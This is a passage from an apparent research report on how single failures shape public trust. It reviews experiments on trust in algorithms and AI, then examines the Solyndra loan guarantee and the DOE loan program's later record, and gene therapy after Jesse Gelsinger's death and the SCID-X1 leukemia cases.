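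The evidence covers only two forecasting tasks, and the effect presumably disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In one of the four studies, the result among participants who had seen the model perform better could also have been due to chance.

### Slower and narrower reactions

Some experiments find that people react too little instead. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, for a total of 7,200 trials. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy on each task in advance and compared people's estimates of it with those of an ideal observer who uses the same Beta arithmetic as in the loan example. People changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have. In the loan example, updating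 half as much after one default would raise the estimate from 10 percent to about 14 percent instead of 18.

People in this experiment saw a result on every trial, whereas survey respondents read one story chosen because something went wrong. This may be why people in the experiment were slower to react, though Biswas and colleagues did not test that. Beliefs did carry over from one task to the next, even though the tasks had little in common. When people's belief in the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was three to four points higher.

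In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician working with an AI. When the technician performed badly, trust in the technician fell, but trust in the AI and in the team did not fall detectably. This suggests that people can limit blame to the one who failed. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers did not test whether trust fell significantly more for the technician than for the AI.

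Researchers also disagree about whether people distrust algorithms to begin with. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and note that many already rely on algorithms such as Google Search and Netflix. This is compatible with the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants had more confidence in the model than in themselves until they saw it make mistakes.

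### What softens the reaction

In a study of 403 people, Longoni and colleagues closed the gap between expectations for algorithms and for people by telling some readers that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have little in common. Expectations that the next algorithm would fail dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. This is encouraging for a program whose failure really was isolated, but the reassurance came from a neutral source and nobody contradicted it.

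In the other study, of 304 people, some readers learned that the second state's algorithm would only assist a human official, who would make the final decision. They gave it a failure rating of 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone and 4.60 for a person. The first state's algorithm had no such supervision, so these readers may have reasonably concluded that the second arrangement was safer.

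Evidence that a system can improve also helps. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, and that pointing out that algorithms can learn reduces this aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in three studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Outside control may help too. In Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey, the most important preconditions for trust in GM food regulation included labeling, public consultation, a test to detect GM produce, and making companies liable for damage.

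None of these experiments tests an apology. The closest is a robot study, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026). Trust in the robot depended on the type of failure and on how much awareness of the failure the robot showed, and the effect of awareness varied with the type of failure. An admission may therefore work for some mistakes and not for others. Miller and Reeves found that elected executives keep more support when they accept blame, which is closer to politics, but their finding concerns support for the politician, not the program.

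In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), researchers varied whether an AI intervened in an advisor's work, and whether it did so proactively or reactively. The advisor's errors reduced trust by about the same amount in every version. A program that finds its own mistakes may get less credit than its managers expect.

### From a survey answer to a budget

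Nearly all of these experiments record what people say within minutes of reading a story or watching a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose with money at stake, but only a few dollars, and they finished within the hour. A legislator deciding on a program's budget weighs hearings, lobbying and party loyalty over months, and under Weaver's theory may act without any change of belief. Even a large effect in a survey could fade before the next budget, or campaigners could sustain it for years.

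The stories are also simpler than most real failures. Longoni and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the decision was plainly wrong, so their experiments don't show how people react when the error is disputed. After a real failure, officials and their critics often disagree for years about whether anyone made an error.

None of these experiments tests trust in a public evaluator of AI. The consumer bureau and the police department are the closest cases, but each failed at its own work. An evaluator could also fail by approving another organization's system that later causes harm, and people would then have to divide the blame between the evaluator and the developer.

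## Solyndra and the US energy loan program

Since 2007, auditors have followed the loan program that lent to Solyndra, whereas experiments on trust last about an hour. The auditors' reports record who borrowed, who defaulted and when the lending stopped.

### From the 2005 law to the bankruptcy

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed the Department of Energy to guarantee loans for projects that used new technology and reduced pollution. Banks are reluctant to finance the first plant of its kind because nobody knows whether it will work at full scale, and Congress wanted the guarantees to overcome that reluctance. The department invited applications in 2006 but approved none until 2009.

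In February 2009, during a recession, Congress added a second kind of guarantee. The original kind came under section 1703 of the law and the new one under section 1705. The new section covered renewable power, transmission lines and advanced biofuels, and it accepted projects that used technology already on the market. It was also temporary, and the department's authority to issue these guarantees ended on September 30, 2011. A 2007 law had separately allowed the department to lend directly to makers of fuel-efficient cars. One office came to run all three, according to GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programs for Congress.)

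Solyndra, of Fremont, California, received the first guarantee. Its panels held thin-film solar cells in rows of cylinders. The panels were light, resisted wind and did not require holes in the roof, according to ENR's *Solyndra Bankruptcy Puts DOE on Hot Seat*. Energy Secretary Steven Chu made a conditional offer in March 2009, and in September the department approved a $535 million guarantee for a new factory. President Obama visited the factory.

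The Department of Energy guaranteed Solyndra's entire loan. Under the department's rules, the Federal Financing Bank, a government corporation supervised by the Treasury, funds any loan with a full guarantee, so no private lender had money at stake in the loan.

By early 2011 the company needed more money. In February the department restructured the loan and put part of its claim behind those of Solyndra's private investors. In a hypothetical case, a failed company's assets sell for $100 million, and it owes new investors $75 million and the government at least $100 million. The government would collect the whole $100 million if it were first in line, but $25 million if it were behind the investors. Lenders sometimes accept such terms because they might recover even less if the company collapsed immediately. Also in February, staff of a House oversight subcommittee began investigating the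 guarantee and the restructuring.

Solyndra filed for bankruptcy on September 6, 2011, after drawing about $528 million of its federal loan. It stopped production and laid off 1,100 employees. FBI agents raided the company that week. The subcommittee questioned officials at two hearings, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published as *Solyndra and the DOE Loan Guarantee Program* (2013) and *Continuing Developments Regarding the Solyndra Loan Guarantee* (2013). In the Senate, where Democrats had a majority, the energy committee decided not to hold hearings. The failure became an issue in the 2012 presidential campaign. The Justice Department also investigated but, Bloomberg reported, told the Energy Department's inspector general in early 2015 that it would not bring criminal charges.

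### How the department assessed the loan

An application went first to a credit committee, which judged the borrower's finances and technology, then to a board of senior officials, and finally to the energy secretary. The law also required the department to consult the Treasury on the terms, and *Consultation on Solyndra Loan Guarantee Was Rushed* (2012), by the Treasury's Office of Inspector General, describes that consultation. Two Treasury staff watched a rehearsal of the presentation on March 16, 2009. The next day the White House budget office warned the Treasury that Energy Secretary Steven Chu could sign at any moment. The Treasury asked for more time and got until noon on March 20, but agreed to finish on March 19 so that the department could issue its press release the following morning.

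Treasury's reviewers had about one day. They objected that debt would cover 73 percent of the project's cost and said it should cover 65 percent. They wanted a partial guarantee, so that a private lender would bear some of the risk, and they asked what claim the government would have on Solyndra's patents after a default. A Treasury employee wrote in an internal email that "the train really has left the station on this deal." Treasury officials later told the auditors that a day had been enough and that the Energy Department had dealt with all their comments, but they had kept no record of how.

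The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) presents the findings of a four-year investigation. Investigators concluded that Solyndra had given the department inaccurate and misleading information, both when it applied and while it was drawing the money. They placed most of the blame on company officials, but also found that the department had received information that would have cast doubt on Solyndra's earlier claims if staff had looked more closely. Power Magazine's *OIG* reports that Solyndra had told the department it had firm sales contracts, while its filing with securities regulators described only framework agreements. The article also raises political pressure as a possible reason for the poor checking.

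In KSL's *Solyndra misrepresented facts to get loan guarantee*, a lawyer for the former chief executive denied that the company had misled anyone and blamed cheap panels subsidized by China. *Beyond Solyndra* (Kao, 2013), a law review article, also attributes the failure to market conditions, along with the company's business model, and finds no fault in the loan program that would explain it. Falling prices can explain why Solyndra could not repay, while the misleading claims can explain why the Department of Energy lent so much to a company in that position.

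Whether Solyndra was an isolated failure depends partly on the Department of Energy's checks, which auditors found weak. For its 2012 report *DOE Loan Guarantees*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed applications and found problems that officials could not produce enough documents to resolve. In 2014 GAO reported that the department had made loans and paid out money from 2009 to 2013 without a fully developed system for monitoring the loans.

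The Department of Energy sometimes had information about Solyndra's financial condition. A weekly report to the department in August 2011 listed the company's cash at $5.0 million and its sales over seven weeks at $5.3 million. Neilson, a former FBI agent who investigated the bankruptcy, concluded that the department had everything it needed to judge the company's condition, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Department of Energy knew of Solyndra risks, former FBI agent finds*.

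### How the other borrowers did

If the department's checks were faulty, other loans should have gone bad too. The first outside attempt to find out came within months, when the White House asked Herbert Allison, who had run the Treasury's bank rescue program, to examine the portfolio in 60 days. Allison's *Report of the Independent Consultant's Review* (2012) covers 30 loans worth $23.8 billion, but leaves out Solyndra and Beacon Power, an energy storage company that had also gone bankrupt.

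Allison estimated the expected loss on these loans at $2.7 billion, slightly below the department's estimate of $2.9 billion. Allison also calculated that private investors would have wanted a discount of $5.0 billion to $6.8 billion to buy the loans, because they expect payment for extra risks, such as being unable to sell quickly. A government that plans to keep the loans for decades does not bear those risks, so the $2.7 billion estimate was the better guide to what taxpayers would lose. Allison still found that key jobs were vacant or had only acting heads, lines of authority were unclear, and nobody had defined the law's vague test of a "reasonable prospect of repayment." Allison recommended a chief risk officer, independent of the loan office, and an early warning system.

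Federal agencies have to set money aside for expected losses when they lend. The amount is called the credit subsidy cost. If a $100 million loan has a 20 percent chance of default, and the government would recover 55 percent of the money after a default, the expected loss is

$100 million × 0.20 × (1 − 0.55) = $9 million.

By November 2014 the Department of Energy had set aside about $4.6 billion to cover the expected cost of loans and guarantees worth about $28 billion. Such estimates take account of interest and the timing of payments as well as the risk of default. The Government Accountability Office reported that the expected net cost over the life of the portfolio had fallen to $2.21 billion, including $807 million for five borrowers that had defaulted.

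That total combines programs whose expected costs moved in opposite directions. The expected cost of the guarantee program, which had backed Solyndra, rose from $1.33 billion to $1.81 billion, mainly because of defaults. The expected cost of the car loans fell from $3.16 billion to $404 million, mostly because one borrower's credit rating improved. The portfolio as a whole was therefore expected to cost less than the department had first forecast, but the guarantees alone were expected to cost about a third more.

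The defaults were also concentrated in a few kinds of business. This table rearranges GAO's data for November 2014.

| Kind of project | Projects | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants, transmission and biomass | 21 | 0 |
| Established carmakers | 2 | 0 |
| Start-up carmakers | 3 | 2 |
| Solar panel factories | 3 | 2 |
| Energy storage | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 5 |

One of the three solar factories had not drawn any of its money, so six borrowers in the last three groups had taken public money, and five of them had defaulted. None of the other 23 projects had defaulted. The difference is partly because a power plant usually has a customer under contract, whereas a factory has to find buyers at the market price. The fall in panel prices that hurt Solyndra would also have hurt the other solar factory, but it probably did not hurt developers who were buying panels. The price fall looks like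 a common cause of default within one small group of borrowers, not across the program.

The sixth borrower, Tesla, took a $465 million loan to make electric cars and repaid it in 2013, nine years early. The repayment did not make up for the loss on Solyndra, because a lender earns only interest from a success and can lose nearly everything in a failure. Defenders of the program often cite Tesla alongside Solyndra. Tesla is better evidence of what the program could do for an industry than of its financial returns, though nobody can know whether the company would have found the money elsewhere.

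Government lending officials made a simpler argument in Breaking Energy's *Energy Department's Loan Portfolio Continues Strong Performance While Deploying Innovation* (2014). They pointed out that losses of about $780 million were smaller than the $810 million or more in interest that borrowers had already paid. Several news outlets then mistook the Energy Department's forecast of $5 billion in lifetime interest for profit, but the department borrows most of the money it lends and pays interest on it.

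*Energy Dominance Financing 101*, from the policy group ClearPath, claims a net gain for taxpayers because interest came to 6.6 percent of the money paid out and losses to 1.1 percent. Those percentages match interest and losses divided by all the loans issued by September 2025, about half of which had not yet been paid out. As a share of the money paid out, losses were 2.1 percent, according to the Department of Energy's *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary*. The comparison also ignores the government's borrowing costs.

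By February 28, 2026, the office had issued $124.7 billion in loans and guarantees and paid out $50.9 billion. Borrowers had repaid $17.6 billion of principal and $6.6 billion in interest. Actual and estimated losses were $1.03 billion, or 2.0 percent of the money paid out, according to the Department of Energy's *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation*. Solyndra accounts for about half of that. Total losses have grown by only about $250 million since 2014, but much of the money is still on loan to borrowers who could default in the years ahead, so the loss rate could change.

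### Did the failure stop the lending?

After the autumn of 2011, the office guaranteed no loans for clean energy projects other than nuclear power until June 2022, when it backed a hydrogen storage plant in Utah. That gap is the main evidence that Solyndra damaged the program.

The section 1705 deadline explains why the gap began. Congress had set the date 31 months in advance, and the department issued most of its guarantees in 2011 as the deadline approached. In 2009 and 2010, while Solyndra was still in business, Congress also cut the money for section 1705 from nearly $6 billion to about $2.5 billion to pay for other priorities.

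The older section 1703 did not expire, and in November 2014 the department could still guarantee about $28.7 billion under it. But its terms were much less attractive, because borrowers generally had to pay their own credit subsidy cost. The company in the example above would have owed $9 million before it received anything, and a riskier company would have owed more, so the companies that most needed a guarantee found it hardest to afford one. In April 2011 Congress provided $170 million to cover these costs for renewable energy and efficiency projects, but the department expected this to support only about $848 million in guarantees.

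The car loans are a better test of whether officials became more cautious, because neither a legal deadline nor a lack of money can explain why lending paused. The program had no expiry date, companies could apply at any time, and Congress had already paid the subsidy costs. More than $16 billion in lending authority was still available in 2014. Yet Allison counted five car loans in November 2011, GAO counted the same number three years later, and there were eight by September 2024.

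Solyndra may not explain all of the fall in lending. The last of the five loans to carmakers dates from March 2011, six months before Solyndra's bankruptcy, and two of the car start-ups later failed, which would have made officials wary in any case. Some of the fall may also reflect less need for the loans, because established carmakers had recovered from the recession and could borrow privately, and private finance for solar power became easier to find during the decade.

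The department was also slow to invite applications. Three invitations were open at the end of 2014, accounting for much of the remaining section 1703 authority. The first, for fossil fuels, opened in December 2013. The one for renewable energy and efficiency followed in July 2014, nearly three years after Solyndra failed. The delay is consistent with officials fearing another scandal, but none of the auditors tested that explanation. The inspector general listed "a loss of confidence in the loan guarantee program" among the reasons for publishing the 2015 findings but did not measure that loss.

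The political attack is easier to document, and it began before the bankruptcy. Kao writes that the program was a target before Congress had given it any money, and the House investigation had been running for seven months when the company failed. Birkland's account of focusing events would predict this, since the people with a remedy ready are those who already opposed the program. House Republicans passed a No More Solyndras Act in September 2012 to wind down the guarantees, but the Senate did not take it up, and Congress left most of the lending authority in place. In 2017 the first Trump administration asked Congress to close the program, and Congress refused. Applicants could still see that an administration opposed to the program was unlikely to approve them, and the office received only about ten applications a year between 2016 and 2020.

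The program kept most of its legal authority but made little use of it for about a decade. Lending stopped suddenly in 2011 because part of that authority expired. Caution and political hostility probably did much to prolong the pause, and the car loans are the best evidence of this. But nobody has separated Solyndra's effect from those of other defaults, easier private credit and the 2016 election.

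### The revival

Two laws passed in 2021 and 2022, about a decade after the office's best-known failure, reversed the decline. They raised the office's lending authority from about $40 billion to more than $400 billion, and applications rose to more than 80 a year. One of the new programs, section 1706, received $250 billion to renew or replace existing energy infrastructure.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Prospective Considerations for the Loan Authority Supported Under the Loan Programs Office* (2022) warned the energy secretary that more money would need better controls. Its concerns included too few federal staff, weak procedures and possible conflicts of interest. The Loan Programs Office grew from 104 people in 2020 to 412 in 2024, but according to GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2025), it closed one loan in 2023 against a target of 17. The median time for each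 stage of review was 19 to 41 percent longer than before 2012. Officials blamed the number of applications, their poor quality and the complexity of the projects. Some of the delay may be useful, since the Treasury had only one day to consider the Solyndra loan.

The office sped up its lending again as the administration neared its end. In the last three months of 2024, it closed 11 loans and guarantees worth $24.4 billion, about half the value of everything it had ever closed. GAO's auditors also found that its written guidance was out of date and sometimes wrong, including 11 references to forms or documents that did not exist or that nobody used. They concluded that the office could not ensure consistent and accurate reviews. The default record is somewhat reassuring about the loans of 2009 to 2011, but it cannot yet show whether the loans of late 2024 were sound.

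The second Trump administration kept the program but changed what it finances. In 2025 Congress extended section 1706 to September 30, 2028, and renamed it the Energy Dominance Financing Program. In January 2026 the department announced that it was restructuring, revising or eliminating more than $83 billion in Biden-era loans and commitments (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Reins in Over $83 Billion in Biden-Era Loans*, 2026). Officials removed wind and solar from loans to utilities and turned to nuclear plants, gas, minerals and the grid. The largest package, $26.5 billion, went to the Southern Company, a utility group in Georgia and Alabama (Department of Energy, *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year*, 2026). In November the department closed a $480 million loan for oil and gas production in the Gulf (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Closes $480 Million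 Loan to Expand American Energy Production*, 2026).

By October 2026 the Trump administration had used $56 billion of the $250 billion and the Biden administration $47 billion, leaving $147 billion, according to the EFI Foundation's *The Clock Is Ticking on DOE’s Loan Authority* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the loan programs the department's "most efficient tool" for helping new energy technologies. For 2027, the administration asked Congress to cancel $2.3 billion in unused subsidy for loans to car manufacturers, because that program had mostly financed electric vehicles, and proposed $200 million toward guarantees for advanced nuclear reactors. The request, the Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, repeats a rule against placing the department's loans behind other debt in violation of the 2005 law, the issue raised by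 the 2011 restructuring.

Kao distinguishes between critics who alleged favoritism, critics who thought loan guarantees do not work, and critics who objected to subsidizing renewable energy. A Republican administration has now lent more under section 1706 than its predecessor did, with far less of it going to renewables. The objection to renewable subsidies has therefore had the most lasting influence on policy. Solyndra may have made that objection easier to argue, but a party that prefers gas and nuclear power would have had reason to redirect the money anyway.

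### Do loan guarantees fail by design?

The second objection, which the economist Veronique de Rugy put to Congress in 2012, applies whoever is in power. In *Assessing the Department of Energy Loan Guarantee Program*, she argues that Solyndra's failure is only one aspect of a more basic problem. A guarantee moves risk from lenders to taxpayers, who pay if the project fails but do not share the profit if it succeeds. A lender protected from loss has little reason to check the borrower. Cheap credit also draws capital away from better projects and rewards companies for pleasing politicians, so on this view a guarantee can do harm even if it costs the government nothing.

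Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, argues in *15 Billion in Taxpayer Backed Loan Guarantees* that the defaults of Solyndra and others show that the program is broken and could cost taxpayers billions.

Solyndra illustrates the weakness de Rugy describes. Its only lender was a government body that could not lose money on the loan, and the department that would bear any loss was in a hurry. This arrangement was common, as car loans and fully guaranteed loans made up more than 80 percent of the portfolio in 2014. But private investors also lost their own money in Solyndra, so having something at stake did not protect them from misjudging the solar market.

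De Rugy's figure of $6.7 million per job is misleading. She divides about $16 billion in section 1705 guarantees by 2,378 permanent jobs, but most borrowers repay, so the program costs much less than the amount it guarantees. GAO reported an expected cost of $1.81 billion for all the guarantees, including those under section 1703, which is about $760,000 per job. That is still a high price if the purpose was employment, which supports her conclusion that the program did poorly at creating jobs.

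Defenders point out that Congress expected some borrowers to fail and provided money to cover the losses. With 30 projects of this kind, at least one default was close to certain, and avoiding all defaults would have meant lending only to companies that banks would already finance. Jonathan Silver, who ran the loan office in 2011, said that Solyndra should not overshadow the rest of its work. Kao agrees that guarantees can work but thinks Congress gave the department contradictory instructions by telling it both to support untried technology and to finance commercial projects quickly. Officials could therefore be accused of failing whatever they chose.

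De Rugy and Kao both describe a portfolio made up mostly of fairly safe loans. De Rugy calculates that nearly 90 percent of the guaranteed money since 2009 went to lower-risk power plants, many of them backed by large companies. The chief executive of NRG, the largest recipient under section 1705, said that in 20 years in the power industry he had seen nothing less risky than the company's subsidized solar projects. Kao, like de Rugy, sees the low risk as a sign that the department missed some of its goals. The office's current guidelines allow it to consider borrowers with about a 49 percent chance of default over ten years, but its 2 percent loss rate suggests that it has seldom lent them much.

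The loss rate that defenders cite most often is weaker support for the program than it looks, because it comes largely from borrowers who may not have needed the help. Defaults and interest payments don't show whether they needed it. That would take evidence of what private lenders would have offered them. De Rugy's best evidence is the borrowers who paid on time. Solyndra adds little to her case, because a program that took the risks Congress described in 2005 would probably have had more failures like it.

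## Gene therapy after the death of Jesse Gelsinger

The Energy Department could expect some borrowers to default, and it set money aside to cover the losses. Researchers who test a new treatment on people expect some harm too, but they may expose only volunteers who know and accept the risks. So when a volunteer dies, people want to know what the researchers knew beforehand and whether they told the volunteer.

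### The trial

Gene therapy is meant to treat disease by giving a patient's cells new genetic material, often a working copy of a faulty gene. DNA does not easily enter cells by itself, so researchers usually deliver the gene in a virus, called a vector, that they have altered to make it harmless.

Jesse Gelsinger had an inherited shortage of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that keeps ammonia from building up in the blood. Babies with the severe form usually fall into a coma soon after birth, and half die within a month. Gelsinger had a milder form and controlled it with a low-protein diet and nearly 50 pills a day, according to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019). A University of Pennsylvania team led by the geneticist James Wilson had put a working OTC gene into a weakened adenovirus, a type of cold virus. The team hoped to treat babies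 eventually, but first it had to learn what dose people could tolerate. It tested six increasing doses, each on a different group of volunteers, and did not expect the treatment to improve their health.

Gelsinger was the 18th volunteer and belonged to the group that received the highest dose. Doctors infused the virus into an artery leading to his liver. Within a day he was disoriented and showed signs of jaundice, and then his kidneys, liver and lungs failed. He died on September 17, 1999, four days after the infusion. An NIH newsletter article, Pollner (2000), in *Gene Therapy Trial and Errors Raise Scientific, Ethical, and Oversight Questions*, called it the first reported death of a gene therapy patient from the therapy itself. (The NIH, the National Institutes of Health, is the main US government funder of medical research.)

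Another volunteer received the same dose and had only a brief inflammatory reaction, according to *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors*. Wilson came to believe that Gelsinger had once caught a similar virus, and that his antibodies made the second exposure worse. In Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), Wilson said that nobody could prove this because no blood from before the treatment remained. Researchers have since mixed a frozen sample with the carrier virus and found that immune cells released very large amounts of IL-6, the inflammatory signal that had stayed high in Gelsinger's blood. That fits Wilson's explanation but does not prove it.

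If Wilson is right, the cause of Gelsinger's death could also have affected other patients. It required a very high dose and a particular immune history, but anyone who had caught a cold from certain adenoviruses could share that history, and about a quarter of registered gene therapy trials used adenoviruses.

### What the researchers had not disclosed

Journalists and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, soon found that the Penn team had broken several rules. The team had promised the FDA stricter entry criteria but never adopted them. It did not pause the trial or promptly tell the agency when two earlier volunteers had serious side effects. Gelsinger's ammonia level was high just before the infusion, but the team went ahead because the level had been acceptable when he enrolled three months earlier. Wilson later admitted that the trial's written plan had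 not made clear when the ammonia limit applied.

The consent process drew the harshest criticism. Nobody had told Gelsinger about the earlier side effects or two monkeys that had died after high doses of adenovirus. *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, a review article, describes their fatal liver damage as similar to his. Wilson also had a stake in the company that owned the technology, though he denied that money had influenced the study.

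In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human research at Wilson's institute, and the university eventually closed the program. The university settled with Gelsinger's family and paid the federal government $514,000. In 2005 Wilson accepted five years of restrictions on his work with human subjects.

After Gelsinger's death, the NIH asked every registered researcher using adenoviruses for safety data and received many late reports. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* puts the total at 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which the NIH had never seen. The NIH later raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*.

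The NIH counts any death, hospital stay or similar event during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it, and many volunteers were already gravely ill. The 691 events were therefore not all injuries from gene therapy. But NIH staff could hardly tell which ones the treatment had caused while most of the reports were missing.

The missing reports also undermined the NIH's earlier decision to relax its review of gene therapy trials. At first, an NIH advisory committee publicly reviewed every trial. By 1995 it had approved 149, more than 1,000 patients had enrolled worldwide, and many of the feared harms had not appeared. The NIH then exempted routine trials from full review, and in October 1997 it ended the committee's power to approve trials. Amy Patterson, the NIH official in charge of this oversight, gave this history to a Senate subcommittee and noted that the duty to report serious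 events never changed (*Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D*, 2000). Researchers often ignored that duty, so the good record behind the decision was at least partly due to missing reports. According to California Healthline, officials at the same hearing had "no explanation" for the gaps and said that staff shortages had made them rely on scientists' written reports instead of inspections.

The damage done by the death can be roughly separated from the damage done by the concealment. An NIH working group reviewed more than 70 adenovirus trials with over 1,200 participants and advised that such research continue with more caution. In March 2000 the advisory committee rejected a petition for a temporary moratorium on trials with viral carriers, a decision that the industry group BIO (2000) applauded. By then the Penn violations and the missing reports were public, so officials knew about them and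 still did not think they justified stopping the field. Penn received the heaviest penalties, for its conduct. Other teams were supervised more strictly and had to submit monitoring plans to the FDA.

If a fully informed volunteer had died of an unforeseeable reaction in a well-run trial, the field would probably have faced a pause and some trouble recruiting. The failure to report harm implicated other teams more than the fatal reaction did, because many of them had not reported harm either. The lapse in reporting was a common-cause failure, while the fatal reaction was closer to an isolated one. Still, the NIH had not enforced its reporting rule for years, and it checked compliance only after a death.

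### The leukemia cases

The field's second setback came from its first clear success. In 2000, doctors in France reported that they had treated children with SCID-X1, an inherited disorder in which key immune cells do not develop, so that ordinary infections can kill. The doctors took stem cells from each child's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to insert a working gene, and returned the cells. A retrovirus inserts the gene it carries into the cell's own chromosomes, so all the cell's descendants inherit it and the treatment can last for years. But nobody could control where in the chromosomes the gene would land. In some cells it landed near LMO2, a gene that can drive cancer, and switched it on, causing those cells to multiply uncontrollably.

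Five of the 20 children in the European trials developed leukemia, according to *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine*. Four were among the ten children treated in France, and one of the five died. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* adds a sixth case, fifteen years later.

The first child fell ill in August 2002 and the FDA learned of the second by January 2003. Suppose that 1 child in 1,000 gets leukemia for unrelated reasons, which is higher than the real rate. Among ten children, the chance of at least one unrelated case is about 1 percent, so a single case is suspicious but could be bad luck. The chance of at least two is

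1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. After the second case, coincidence was no longer a serious explanation, and the insertions near LMO2 supplied a mechanism. The fault lay in the way the carrier worked, so every child who had received it was at risk, however careful the doctors had been.

The FDA responded with a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial until the agency is satisfied it can proceed safely. In January 2003 it halted all trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. Its advisers met at the end of February, and in April it eased the ban, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. The hold covered only the suspected cause, so trials that used other viruses or put retroviruses into other kinds of cell could continue. Retroviruses were then the most common carrier, used in 28 percent of all gene therapy trials, so banning every use of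 them would have stopped a lot of research that did not involve blood stem cells. The 2000 hold at Penn was similarly limited to one institute, because regulators had found the misconduct there.

The treatment also remained the best evidence that gene therapy could work. The American and European gene therapy societies argued that doctors should weigh the risk of leukemia against the alternatives, such as bone marrow transplants from imperfectly matched donors. Gene therapy could still be the better choice for a child with no good donor.

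### Was there a dark age?

Jennifer Doudna, the biochemist who codiscovered the gene-editing tool CRISPR, told Distillations magazine that Gelsinger's death made gene therapy "go away, mostly, for at least a decade." She recalled that researchers did not want the term in their grant applications. The magazine also writes that the field collapsed suddenly. Trial approvals before and after his death should show whether it did.

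Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues (2004), in *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004*, counted new trials each year from regulators' records, publications and personal contacts:

| 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 51 | 79 | 64 | 113 | 94 | 96 | 76 | 53 |

After the death, approvals fell from 113 to 94, which was still more than in any year before 1999. They averaged 80 a year in the four years after 1999, compared with 65 a year in the four years before. Approvals did fall by half in the four years from 1999, but 1999 was an exceptionally high year.

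The counts include only 790 of the 918 trials in the database. The figure for 2003 may also be low, because the data closed in January 2004, when late entries were still possible. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017), which used a later version of the same database, gives 117 trials for 1999 instead of 113.

Timing is a bigger problem because a team may spend years preparing a trial. Many approvals in 2000 and 2001 probably reflect plans made before Gelsinger died, and the effect of his death may have shown up only later. The leukemia cases cannot have caused most of the drop in 2002, since the first child fell ill in August. The drop could be a delayed effect of Gelsinger's death, but it could also reflect the collapse in technology and biotechnology shares that began in March 2000, which would have made private money scarcer regardless of his death.

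The long-term trend looks more like a lost decade than a collapse. According to Hanna and colleagues, approvals did not pass their 1999 peak until 2008, when there were 120. They fell again between 2009 and 2012, then reached 163 in 2015. The paper attributes the falls to reports of harm to patients but does not test this against other explanations, such as the 2008 financial crisis.

Public funding did not collapse either. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy research in 1995. Strickland reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld Today that the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, said in mid-1999 that support had risen by 80 percent since 1995, which implies about $360 million. Funding was $410 million in fiscal 2003, including $39 million for clinical trials (NIH, 2004), and fell to $325 million in 2007 (NIH, 2008). It may have dipped between 1999 and 2003, but it was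 still substantial four years after the death.

Gene therapy lost ground relative to the rest of medicine. Congress roughly doubled the NIH's total budget between 1998 and 2003, and if gene therapy had kept its 1999 share, it would have received about $600 million by 2003. From 2003 to 2007, its funding fell by 21 percent while NIH spending on genetics rose by 15 percent and on stem cells by 26 percent. A review article, *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle*, attributes a sharp decline in research funding to the setbacks. Total funding did not decline sharply before 2003, but the loss of share and the later fall are consistent with a milder version of that claim.

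Company investment is harder to trace, since companies rarely publish what they spend on one technique. In 1995 an NIH panel thought industry was already spending more than the NIH and paying for a large share of trials. In February 2000 the NIH was supporting or running 157 gene transfer trials, but researchers had registered 372 with it since the field began, so other funders, many of them companies, must have paid for many of the trials. Some of the fall in approvals after 2001 was probably due to companies pulling out. Hanna and colleagues write that investors' enthusiasm returned in about 2012, and cite a survey that found four times as many gene therapies in development in 2015 as in 2012.

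### A field already in trouble

Wilson told Scientific American that the death "clearly was a precipitating event" but that the field was going to run into difficulty anyway. He has an obvious interest in that view, because it makes his trial less responsible for what followed. But others had described the field's difficulties long before Gelsinger died.

Varmus had asked a panel to judge whether the NIH was spending its gene therapy money well. *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) found that more than 100 approved trials had not definitively shown that gene therapy helped anyone. Every available gene carrier had shortcomings, and nobody had permanently corrected a genetic disease by this method, even in a mouse. The panel thought only a minority of the clinical studies could yield useful basic information. It warned that researchers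 and their sponsors were overselling their results, which threatened confidence in the field, and it advised the NIH not to expand its special gene therapy programs.

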